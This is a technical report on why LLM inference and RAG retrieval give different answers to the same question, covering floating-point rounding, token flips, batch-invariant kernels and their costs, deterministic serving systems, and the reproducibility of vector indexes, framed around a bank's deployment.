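Yuan and colleagues report a case in which a different configuration changed the model's next word. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under a different configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". The logit gap was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so the two logits were probably one rounding step apart in the first run and tied in the second. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding typically breaks a tie by choosing the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary.

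*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) confirms that flips are mostly swaps between the leading candidates. In four of the five models tested, the replacement token was one of the top two in 94–99% of flips and always one of the top three. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about a tenth of the replacements came from outside the top 50.

They also tested whether errors build up over the course of an answer, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, by checking whether the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens drift increasingly far from those of a reference run. In all five models, the deviation stayed flat until the first flip and then jumped, by a factor of more than 40 in Llama-3.1-8B. The risk per token therefore doesn't seem to rise as the answer gets longer.

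### How often does it happen?

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching changed the most likely next token in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters. They ran existing text through it alone and in a batch of 32, then compared the results at 32,640 positions. In float16, the most likely token differed at 62 positions, or 0.19%.

All 62 flips occurred where the gap was below 0.05. Only 1,405 positions, 4.3% of the total, had such a small gap, and only 4.4% of those flipped. A flip needs a disturbance larger than the gap and in the right direction, and about half of all disturbances were exactly zero. A flip could still occur at a gap above 0.05, because the largest disturbance was 0.086 in this run and 0.133 on another type of GPU.

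In a separate comparison of formats on one GPU, there were 45 flips in float16, 320 in bfloat16 and none in float32. The smallest disturbance was eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16, as expected from bfloat16's three fewer binary digits of precision.

We can use these counts to estimate how often a whole answer would contain no flips. If each token flips independently with probability p, an answer of n tokens has no flips with probability (1 − p)^n.

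| Format | Flips in 32,640 steps | 30 tokens, no flip | 300 tokens, no flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0 | over 99% | over 97% |
| float16, format comparison | 45 | 96% | 66% |
| float16, first run | 62 | 94% | 57% |
| bfloat16 | 320 | 74% | 5% |

The float32 row uses the highest flip rate compatible with seeing none in 32,640 steps, at 95% confidence.

Independence is a strong assumption, but another of their experiments can be used to check it. They fine-tuned a version of the model on school maths problems and had it answer 256 questions in bfloat16, each one alone and in a batch of 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and 197 of roughly 30,000 steps were mismatched. From these figures, the formula predicts that about 54% of answers would differ somewhere, and 53.8% did.

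The problem can disappear at certain batch sizes and text lengths. In bfloat16, with texts of 256 tokens, batching disturbed the gap at about 54% of steps. With 384 tokens, the rate was about the same in batches of 8 and 16, but zero in a batch of 32. With 512 tokens, batching caused no disturbance at any batch size tested. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would conclude that the server was deterministic. In a RAG system, the prompt length changes whenever the retriever returns longer or shorter passages, so a test at one length does little to predict how the server will behave on the next question.

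Studies differ on which batch sizes cause the most variation. Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more variation in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect between sizes 2 and 64. The three groups measured variation in different ways, so their results may not conflict, but a bank can't use them to choose a safe batch size.

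### Larger models and shorter answers

The rates for a half-billion-parameter model don't carry over directly to the models that companies use. Chu and colleagues tested five models of 1 to 14 billion parameters in bfloat16 on three maths and programming benchmarks, and found flips at 0.32–1.27% of steps. At those rates, the chance that a 300-token answer contains no flips would be between 2% and 38%. The rate did not rise or fall steadily with size. The 14-billion-parameter model flipped less often than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and both flipped more often than Llama-3.1-8B.

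Model size seems to have little effect on the disturbance itself. Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that token probabilities varied by about the same amount in all four. The number of near-ties does differ, depending on training and the task. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used general prose, which has many near-ties because it can usually continue in many ways. They later found that the gap was below 4 at 79–88% of steps for base models on such prose, and at 41% for an instruction-tuned model answering maths questions.

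There is little evidence for much larger models. If two of Qwen3-235B's 1,000-token Feynman answers match less than 8% of the time, the formula implies a flip rate of at least 0.25% per token, similar to the lower end of Chu and colleagues' range. This is a rough estimate from a single prompt.

A short factual answer taken from a passage should be much more consistent than any of these figures imply. In the earlier example, "30" led the next candidate by 8, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips in their maths tests at gaps above 0.875.

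Rounding could more easily change the first word of an answer. If "Unfortunately" and "That depends" are nearly tied as openings, batch size may determine which one the model picks. It is unclear how often this happens in RAG answers, since these flip-rate experiments used encyclopedia text, maths and code. The IBM study used retrieved filings at temperature zero, but it did not record the gaps between the scores of competing words.

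### Reasoning models

Rounding can flip far more tokens when a reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Chu and colleagues measured a flip rate of 1.16% on maths problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. At that rate, a chain of 1,000 tokens has roughly one chance in 100,000 of containing no flip. Even a reply as short as "30 days" therefore carries the flip risk of a long answer if the model reasoned for a page first.

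In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan and colleagues studied the same model, another reasoning model and two non-reasoning ones of similar size. They ran each model with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes.

On a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, or nearly three problems. The two non-reasoning models had standard deviations below 2 points. In float32 the reasoning model's accuracy did not vary. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of that difference comes from the token limits, which were 32,768 for reasoning models and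 2,048 for the others.

Yuan and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that the reasoning models' two most likely tokens were often nearly tied, and that in bfloat16 the first difference often came early, so most of the chain followed from a different beginning. On a larger set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of the model's answers diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32.

But accuracy on those 500 problems had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so either most of the diverging chains ended in the same verdict or the gains and losses cancelled out. The design also exaggerates the variation one customer would see on one server, since it changes the hardware as well as the batch. It better reflects the variation between two banks that run the same model on different machines, or within one provider that does so.

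### What else differs between two runs?

Providers run the same model on many machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the log-probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks. The paper attributes such changes to shared batches and to successive requests going to different GPUs.

Those machines may also use different number formats. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that one copy of a model may run in bfloat16 and another in float16 because of a library default. Across six models, 49–100% of prompts gave different outputs in the two formats on identical hardware, although repeated runs within one format matched bit for bit. With the smallest model, the median gap where outputs diverged was about 0.00001, and about half of the diverging cases were exact ties in bfloat16.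 On one 3-billion-parameter model, switching formats changed whether the answer was correct on 19% of maths questions.

Answers can also change with the attention kernel, the program that computes how a model relates each token to earlier ones. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that switching between two standard kernels changed the text on 39–55% of maths prompts, depending on the model. Repeating the run with the same kernel still changed the text on 0.86% of prompts, and Verma doesn't identify the cause. The serving set-up affects outputs so systematically that *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) could identify the serving software, the attention kernel and the type of GPU from temperature-zero outputs with 100% accuracy.

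Prefix caching is an optimisation especially relevant to RAG. Many servers save the intermediate results for the opening that prompts share and reuse them. In the bank's system, every prompt starts with the same instructions, and popular questions bring up the same passages. Thinking Machines Lab explains how this reuse can change the order of addition. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. A 128-token prompt fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already cached and the kernel handles the cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the other 48, so it adds up five blocks instead of four. The first customer to ask about late fees could then get a different text from the second.

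Verma compared maths answers with prefix caching, a speed setting, on and off. The text differed on 34–47% of questions, depending on the model, but average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Caching turned 1.1–2.0% of answers from right to wrong and a similar or slightly higher share from wrong to right. If that carried over to the bank, which is uncertain, caching would give 11 to 20 of every 1,000 customers a wrong answer instead of a right one, and average accuracy would not show it.

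Mixture-of-experts models may add another source of variation, since a tiny change could send a token to a different part of the network. Hydari and Iqbal stress that this routing is not random. *Variational Routing* (2026) found that adding minute noise sharply changed which experts a model selected, but the noise was artificial, so the experiment does not show that batching disturbs routing in practice. Verma ran one prompt in five batch settings and repeated the whole test five times. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, produced 3.8 different texts on average. Two ordinary models produced one and two, and another mixture-of-experts model also produced two. Verma did not record the routing, and the models differ in other ways, so these results do not show that routing caused the difference. An earlier single run had shown a clearer contrast, four texts against two, but it did not persist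 when he repeated the test.

Finally, a provider can update the model itself. New weights can change a logit by any amount, so the gap condition can't guarantee the same answer, and even the 30 in "30 days" could change.

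## Can the model server be made deterministic, and at what cost?

A bank that runs an open model on its own hardware can stop other customers' requests from changing an answer. It can fix the order in which the server adds numbers, or let the order vary and correct any token that changes as a result. Both approaches slow the server, by from a few per cent to several times.

### Fixing the order of addition

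A kernel is batch-invariant if it returns the same bits for a request however many other requests share the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations in which a language model adds up long lists of numbers.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires one sum per token. The batch-invariant kernel always computes each sum on a single core. With few tokens, this leaves some cores idle, but it adds little time because small batches run quickly anyway.

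GPU libraries choose a tile size and a hardware instruction for matrix multiplication to suit the batch, so the same numbers can be added in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab compiled one configuration, used it for every shape and lost about 20% of the standard library's speed. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kernels cut peak speed by 63% on a matrix from Llama 3.1 8B.

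Attention is harder to make deterministic because, for each token, the model adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. As with prefix caching, the order of addition can depend on how many of those tokens are already in the server's cache. For the 1,000th token, that number is zero if the server computes it together with the rest of the prompt and 999 if it computes it on its own. Thinking Machines Lab's server therefore writes new tokens into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so the kernel always reads one continuous sequence instead of a cached part and a new part.

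The other difficulty arises while the model is generating text. Each request then adds only one new token, but its sum may run over thousands of cached tokens. Computing each sum on one core would leave most of the GPU idle and be too slow with a long cache, so the kernel has to split the sum. The usual method divides the cache evenly into as many pieces as it needs to keep the GPU busy. With 1,000 cached tokens, that might mean four pieces of 250 tokens in one batch and two pieces of 500 in a fuller batch, which changes the order of addition.

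The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces and lets their number vary. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three full pieces and one of 232, so the first 256 tokens are added up together however busy the server is.

The rest of the server has to use the same boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example from SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Two 6,000-token prompts arrive at a server that reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time. Normally it would read all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048 tokens, this cuts the second prompt's second piece after 144 tokens, and the position of the cut depends on the length of the first prompt. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the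 rest for the next round. RAG prompts are long because they contain the retrieved passages, so servers often have to split them.

LMSYS ran several tests of 50 trials each with Qwen3-8B. In standard mode, one test produced 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode all the trials within each test produced the same output.

The bank can benefit from this without decoding greedily. An ordinary sampler can give a request different random numbers when its place in the batch changes. SGLang instead computes random noise from the request's own seed, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. According to SGLang's documentation page *deterministic inference*, each request can carry its own seed. But in a November 2026 test by Xin, Feng and colleagues, reported in *Detent*, SGLang's seeded answers were reproducible when every request in the batch sampled with a temperature,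 and changed in all 20 test conditions in which one other request used greedy decoding or top-p.

### What the kernels cost

Thinking Machines Lab sent 1,000 requests, each with an answer of 90 to 110 tokens, to a server running Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM, another open-source server, took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42.

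The 42-second result means 61.5% more time, or 38% less throughput (requests completed per second). People sometimes confuse the two measures. A reader who took LMSYS's phrase "61.5% slowdown" to mean lost throughput would expect the 1,000 requests to take about 68 seconds. The table gives several results in both measures.

| Measurement | Extra time | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 112% | 53% |
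| Thinking Machines Lab, better attention kernel | 61.5% | 38% |
| LMSYS, SGLang, average of two attention kernels | 34% | 26% |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang, smallest loss | 32% | 24% |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang, largest loss | 56% | 36% |

LMSYS's 34% and Gond and colleagues' 36% look almost the same, but LMSYS reported extra time and Gond and colleagues reported lost throughput.

The loss can be much larger on big models. In tests on models including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%.

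The kernels also slow down every request in the batch, including those that do not need a reproducible answer. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second when SGLang ran 11 requests together. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide for the model-training library verl, advises against using full determinism in production.

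### Writing fast and checking afterwards

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to add computation only to requests that need determinism. For those requests, the server generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them reproducibly and keeps only those that match.

Suppose that the first token of an answer is settled and the fast kernels have written three more. The server runs all four through the model again in a single pass, which shows what the model would write after each one. If the three fast tokens match, the server accepts them and a fourth new token from the pass. If the second fast token does not match, the server keeps the first fast token, replaces the second with the one from the check, discards the third and continues from there. Every check settles at least one new token, and the customer sees a token only after a check has settled it.

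The check must be repeatable. Most GPU kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so LLM-42 always checks the same number of tokens, padding with dummies at the end of an answer. It also replaces the cache entries from the fast pass with those from the check, because a tiny difference in the cache could change a later token even if all earlier tokens matched. The server doesn't check the prompt, because it processes each prompt without mixing in others.

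Checking a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but checking longer stretches makes the server discard more work after a mismatch. With Llama 3.1 8B, the server recomputed 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. The solution was to check short stretches from several requests together.

In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% less than the standard server. When 2% of a larger stream of requests needed deterministic answers, LLM-42's median response took 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds on the standard server and 4.64 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode. The advantage over SGLang's mode shrinks as the share of deterministic requests grows, and at a low load with every request deterministic, LLM-42 was slower.

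LLM-42 also can't share cached results between requests, because it computes prompts and answers in different ways. A bank's RAG system would therefore have to process shared instructions and passages again for every customer.

Chu and colleagues reduce the checking with MarginGate, a system that recomputes a token only when the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold. A rounding error can change a token only when this gap is small. The team raised the threshold until every answer in their tests matched a deterministic reference.

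| Model | Threshold | Tokens checked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

The savings are large for two models and negligible for the third. On the fourth, a reasoning model with many near-ties, checking half the tokens took longer than checking them all, partly because the prototype restarts generation after each correction.

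MarginGate's guarantee holds only if its threshold is large enough. In theory the threshold has to be twice the largest change that rounding can make to a logit, but nobody knows that maximum, because a new prompt could always produce a larger change than any in the tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured changes implied a threshold of 1.8, but 1.7% of answers still differed at a threshold of 2. The reasoning model needed a threshold of 16, so with that model MarginGate would have to check even a token with a lead of 8, like the "30" in "30 days". LLM-42 doesn't have this weakness because it checks every token.

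### Keeping the shape or the kernel fixed

LLM-42's check relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Zhao and colleagues call it position invariance, meaning that a request gets the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. Most fast kernels already have this property. Their system, CoRun, therefore processes each prompt alone and pads the batch to the same size at every generation step. On the large models they tested, CoRun achieved 15–324% higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

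Padding wastes work when the server is quiet, and processing prompts one at a time makes customers wait. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) processes prompts together but gives each one a row of fixed width, so the text in other rows doesn't affect its output. This took less than half as long as vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size, so a bank would have to fill the same number of rows even when traffic is low.

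Qi and colleagues also found a case that batching can't explain. On Nvidia's H100, the default attention kernel gave different answers to the same prompt across runs, even when the prompt ran alone. At the 280th token, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest step in bfloat16 at that size, and the model chose a different token. The variation stopped when they switched that kernel off. This is an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's argument that the computation behind each token always repeats exactly for the same batch. A bank should therefore first test whether its server gives the same answer each time it runs the same request alone.

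Detent, software by Xin and colleagues, makes every request deterministic with the smallest slowdown so far. Many fast kernels are each batch-invariant, but the server chooses between them according to batch size. Detent finds the few batch-dependent values used in that choice and fixes them in advance. There were six for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With Detent, each answer token took 4–17% longer than on the standard server, compared with 67% to more than 900% longer in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. The highest figures come from overloaded servers with a growing queue of requests. When Xin and colleagues ran each system below its own limit, the deterministic modes still took 2.0–2.3 times as long as Detent on the two workloads they report.

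They also compared Detent with their own copy of LLM-42, which ran within 1.1% of the original's speed when serving live requests. Detent makes every request deterministic, but LLM-42's median response still took 15–20% longer than Detent's when only 2% of requests needed determinism. LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster when the servers processed long documents in bulk and at most 20% of requests were deterministic.

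One of their experiments shows how much difference a deterministic server would make to customers. They gave SGLang 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of load. In standard mode, the load changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions to 790 problems but changed the final answer to only 33. With its settings fixed, Detent produced the same text at all three loads and was about as accurate as SGLang's deterministic mode.

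The fixed settings have to suit the traffic. With settings tuned for short chats, Qwen3-30B-A3B took up to 4.2 times as long on long documents as with the right settings. Retuning the server may change some answers, so the bank would have to record the settings along with the model.

### Making flips rarer

The other remedies don't change the order of addition. Computing in float32, the format in which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips, makes each rounding error about 8,000 times smaller than in float16. They estimate that it takes about twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast avoids the extra memory by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to float32 for each calculation. But when Chu and colleagues tested it, four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters took about 4.5 times as long as in bfloat16. Float32 doesn't guarantee the same answer either,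 since two logits can differ by less than its rounding errors. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a few of the reasoning model's answers still diverged.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried training the model to have fewer near-ties. During fine-tuning they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

```
loss = ordinary loss + λ · max(0, m − gap)
```

Here m is the gap they want, called the margin, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A gap wider than m incurs no penalty. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes that batching caused.

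Ordinary fine-tuning had left 53.8% of the small Qwen model's maths answers dependent on the batch. Fine-tuning with the penalty reduced that share to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller margins lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 points.

Flips became rarer, but those that remained occurred at the same gaps as before, with a median of 0.125. The training can't change the size of the rounding errors, and the penalty discourages small gaps but doesn't prevent them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty write that the method "does not, and cannot, deliver determinism". It also had no effect outside the subject of the training data, so a model trained on maths was no more stable when writing code. A bank that used this method would get fewer correct answers in exchange for a reduction in variation that its customers might not notice.

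### What would a full guarantee require?

Batch size is only one of the things that can vary on a server, so a batch-invariant server is not necessarily deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, published in September, give a definition that covers the whole server. In words, if two requests have the same configuration, the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, their logits must be bit-identical at every output position that both runs reach. In symbols:

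```
for any two runs T1 and T2 with the same configuration W:

if    prompt(r1) = prompt(r2)  and  sampler(r1) = sampler(r2)
then  view(r1, T1) ≼ view(r2, T2)  or  view(r2, T2) ≼ view(r1, T1)
```

The requests are r1 and r2. The view of a request is the list of logits and chosen tokens the server produced for it at each position, and ≼ means "is the beginning of". One run may have stopped early, so the shorter list has to match the start of the longer one. W includes the weights, the number format, the hardware and the software. The definition doesn't mention batches or caches, so the results must match even when those differ.

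It also doesn't require a correct answer. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on one Nvidia H200, with two attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and one written in the GPU language Triton. They compared the logits in four situations:

- a prompt processed alone or in a batch with others;
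- a prompt read whole or in chunks;
- the same text written by the model one token at a time or read back as part of a prompt;
- a prompt computed from scratch or with the help of cached results.

The third comparison matters when a server runs short of memory, discards part of its cache, and later has to recompute text the model has already written. The table gives the number of comparisons in which every bit matched.

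| Server and kernel | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Written or read (of 384) | Cache (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| vLLM, standard mode | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, FA3 or Triton | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | | | | |
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
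| SGLang, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |

On Llama, three of the four deterministic set-ups matched in every category. On Gemma, all four had mismatches in every category, including batching, the problem they were built to solve.

Qin and colleagues traced some of the causes. Some of Gemma's attention covers only a window of recent tokens. The FA3 kernel uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it must hide older tokens. The result also affects how the kernel divides up the work, so a longer prompt from another customer can change the rounding. SGLang's Triton kernel uses different algorithms for reading a prompt and writing an answer, which explains why only 3 of 384 comparisons matched.

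These tests were deliberately difficult, using prompts of random tokens with lengths chosen to fall near the boundaries where kernels change their behaviour. And a mismatch in the logits often leaves the text unchanged, so the results don't show how often a bank's customers would get different answers. They do show that a deterministic mode that works for one model may fail for another. Consistent with this, Xin and colleagues found that both servers' deterministic modes passed all their tests with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

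Qin and colleagues then built Vosti, a server designed to meet the definition, and proved that it does under certain assumptions. The first part of the proof covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache. It shows that after every engine step, each cached entry still equals what the server would get by recomputing that stretch of text from scratch. The logits therefore depend only on the configuration and the text so far, not on the server's other activity. A program called Verus checks this part of the proof.

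The second part covers the kernels. A separate checker proves that two uses of the same kernel, such as computing a token alone and computing it in a batch, perform the same operations in the same order on the same inputs.

The proof assumes that the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code, the GPU itself, the checker and the translation between the two parts all work correctly. It also assumes that no infinite or undefined numbers appear in the attention calculation, which the server doesn't check while running. Qin and colleagues therefore tested the server as well, and all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models matched.

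Vosti wrote tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and both servers' standard modes. It also reads prompts more slowly than either server. In Qin and colleagues' main test, Vosti spent over 90% of the time writing. RAG involves more reading than writing, since five 512-token passages alone make a prompt over 2,500 tokens long, and the answer may be a single sentence. A bank could therefore expect worse performance than that test suggests. Vosti also runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the strongest open models.

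### The same machine and the same software

All these guarantees hold only within one configuration. According to Zhao and colleagues, the weights, the sampling settings, the hardware, the software and the way the model is split across GPUs must all stay the same. The split matters because each GPU computes part of a sum, and with more than two parts, the order in which the server adds them can change the result. LMSYS reported in 2025 that SGLang's mode was deterministic on one or two GPUs but needed further work on more. Detent fixes the order for a given number of GPUs, but the answer may still change if the bank moves from four GPUs to eight. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes getting the same answer regardless of the number of GPUs as an open problem that batch-invariant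 kernels had not solved. Xin and colleagues note that the paper's own kernels can do this.

A bank that wants to regenerate an answer a year later would have to keep the old GPUs, or identical ones, with the old software. Storing the answer would be cheaper for most audits.

A customer of a hosted model can't use any of these methods, because the provider chooses the kernels, the hardware and the batches. Providers could offer determinism, though. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the system that trains its V4 model, and LLM-42 can turn determinism on for a single request. Unless its provider offers determinism, a bank that needs the guarantee has to run an open model on GPUs it owns or rents.

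## Does the same question always retrieve the same passages?

A deterministic server guarantees the same answer only for the same prompt, and in a RAG system most of the prompt comes from the retriever. If the retriever returns a different passage, the prompt changes, and the answer can change too.

Searching a finished index twice with the same embedding normally gives the same list, even when the search is approximate. The list can change if a program rebuilds the index, the question reaches a different copy of it, the question's embedding shifts slightly, or the bank adds documents.

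### Exact and approximate search

Exact search compares the question's embedding with every passage's embedding, stored in a plain list called a flat index. It usually scores each pair by the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, and it keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Most embedding models produce embeddings of length 1, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way.

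Nothing in this procedure is random, but the amount of computation grows with the collection. *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (Lin, 2024) compares the speed of exact search and HNSW, a widely used approximate method, on public test collections, using the search library Lucene on a 20-core desktop computer.

| Collection | Documents | Exact, questions per second | HNSW, questions per second |
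|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 260 | 260 |
| Quora | 522,931 | 75 | 200 |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 15 | 140 |
| BioASQ | 14,914,603 | 2.6 | 56 |

Lin saw no compelling advantage to HNSW below a million documents. A bank's policies would probably fill far fewer passages, so the bank could realistically use exact search.

A hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index is a graph that links each passage to some of its near neighbours. The bottom level holds every passage, and each level above holds a random sample of the level below. A search starts from a single passage at the top, moves to whichever linked passage is closest to the question, and drops a level when no linked passage is closer. On the bottom level, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far, often 100 or more, and follows their links until the list stops improving. The search misses a close passage if no passage it visits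 links to it.

An IVF (inverted file) index divides the passages into clusters using k-means, which picks starting centres at random, assigns each passage to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps. A search compares the question with the centres and scans only the nearest few clusters. Suppose passages 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the bank's document land in a cluster about fees, while passage 3, on Premier accounts, lands in a cluster about account types. A search that scans only the fee cluster returns passages 1, 2 and 4 and misses passage 3, although passage 3 is the third closest to the question.

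When either method misses a passage, it usually misses it every time, because a search of a fixed index follows fixed steps. The Premier customer would get the same incomplete list on every attempt.

The usual measure of such misses is recall, the share of the true top k that the search finds. Martinico, Nardini and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* that the most widely used approximate methods don't guarantee any particular recall. Some newer methods do, including the index described in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* (2026), which keeps its guarantee as passages are added and removed. Even with guaranteed recall, two searches can return different lists. If each finds nine of the true top ten, but they miss different passages and add different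 wrong ones, they share only eight of the twelve passages returned between them, a Jaccard overlap of 0.67.

### Building the same index twice

When a program builds the index, HNSW assigns each vector a random level and k-means picks random starting centres. Fixing the random seed makes both choices repeatable.

Insertion order also matters, because each new passage can link only to passages already in the graph. Martinico and colleagues inserted a text collection into hnswlib, the reference implementation of HNSW, in file order and then in random order. With random order, the search found a larger share of the true top ten, by 2 percentage points on average and 3.7 points at a fast search setting. The file stored passages from the same document next to each other, so neighbouring rows were much more alike than random pairs. A bank that loads its policies one document at a time would create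 the same pattern. On a collection without this pattern, the order changed the share by only 0.12 points. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) reports larger effects from deliberately chosen orders, averaging 2.6 points in hnswlib and 6.2 in FAISS, Meta's library for vector search.

Even with a fixed seed and order, the graph can vary if several threads build it together. Each thread takes the next passage and locks a neighbour's list of links while changing it, and the order in which threads do this depends on timing. According to a comment in *test parallel*, test code for the R package RcppHNSW, an index built with more than one thread does not seem to be deterministic.

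Lin built each Lucene index five times to measure how this affects search quality, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. On BioASQ, exact search scored 0.415, and the five HNSW indexes scored 0.011 to 0.020 lower. On a collection of 595,000 news articles, one build scored 0.004 higher than exact search and another scored 0.007 lower. These average differences are small, but they mean that some questions got different documents from one build to the next. A bank that rebuilds its index every night could therefore retrieve different passages for the same question on Monday and Tuesday, even if its documents hadn't changed.

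Index building can be made deterministic with far less slowdown than the model server. *ParlayANN* (2023) inserts passages in batches. The searches for all passages in a batch use the same frozen copy of the graph, so no locks are needed and timing has no effect. Martinico and colleagues use a version of this scheme in their library, kANNolo, and sort the new links before writing them. Two builds with the same seed, data and settings then produce byte-identical indexes on the same kind of machine. Building an index of a million embeddings took 25.6 seconds, the same as with hnswlib.

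### Five identical runs

Wang and Tallent ran the most thorough test of repeated retrieval. Their framework, ReproRAG, built each type of FAISS index five times from the same stored embeddings and ran the same questions against each build. The standard set-up has 100,000 documents and 1,000 questions. Exact search, IVF, two HNSW settings and a method based on random projections all returned the same documents in the same order in every run. Searching the finished index on a GPU did not change the results.

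Splitting the documents across four machines in three different ways also gave identical results. Each machine searched its own share, and one machine then merged the candidates by their true scores in a fixed order, so network delays couldn't affect the list.

Baiqiang's *Final Report* on the project describes libraries like FAISS as "perfectly reproducible out-of-the-box". The experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because it fixed the random seeds and the number of threads. If it used one thread, no race between threads was possible, and if it used more, the identical results show only that thread timing never changed a retrieved list in five runs.

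The experiment also used stored embeddings, and nobody wrote to the indexes during the test, so it does not cover unseeded builds like Lin's, embeddings from a hosted service, or databases that are updated while in use.

### How far can rounding move a passage?

A question's embedding comes from a neural network, so it carries rounding errors just as the generator's logits do. A short calculation shows how much damage these can do. Let q be the question's embedding and a and b the embeddings of two passages, all of length 1. The gap between the two scores is q·a − q·b, which equals q·(a − b). If rounding moves q by a small vector d of length ε, the gap changes by d·(a − b), and

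```
|d · (a − b)|  ≤  |d| × |a − b|  ≤  2ε
```

The first step holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The second holds because two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. Two passages can therefore switch order only if their scores differ by at most 2ε.

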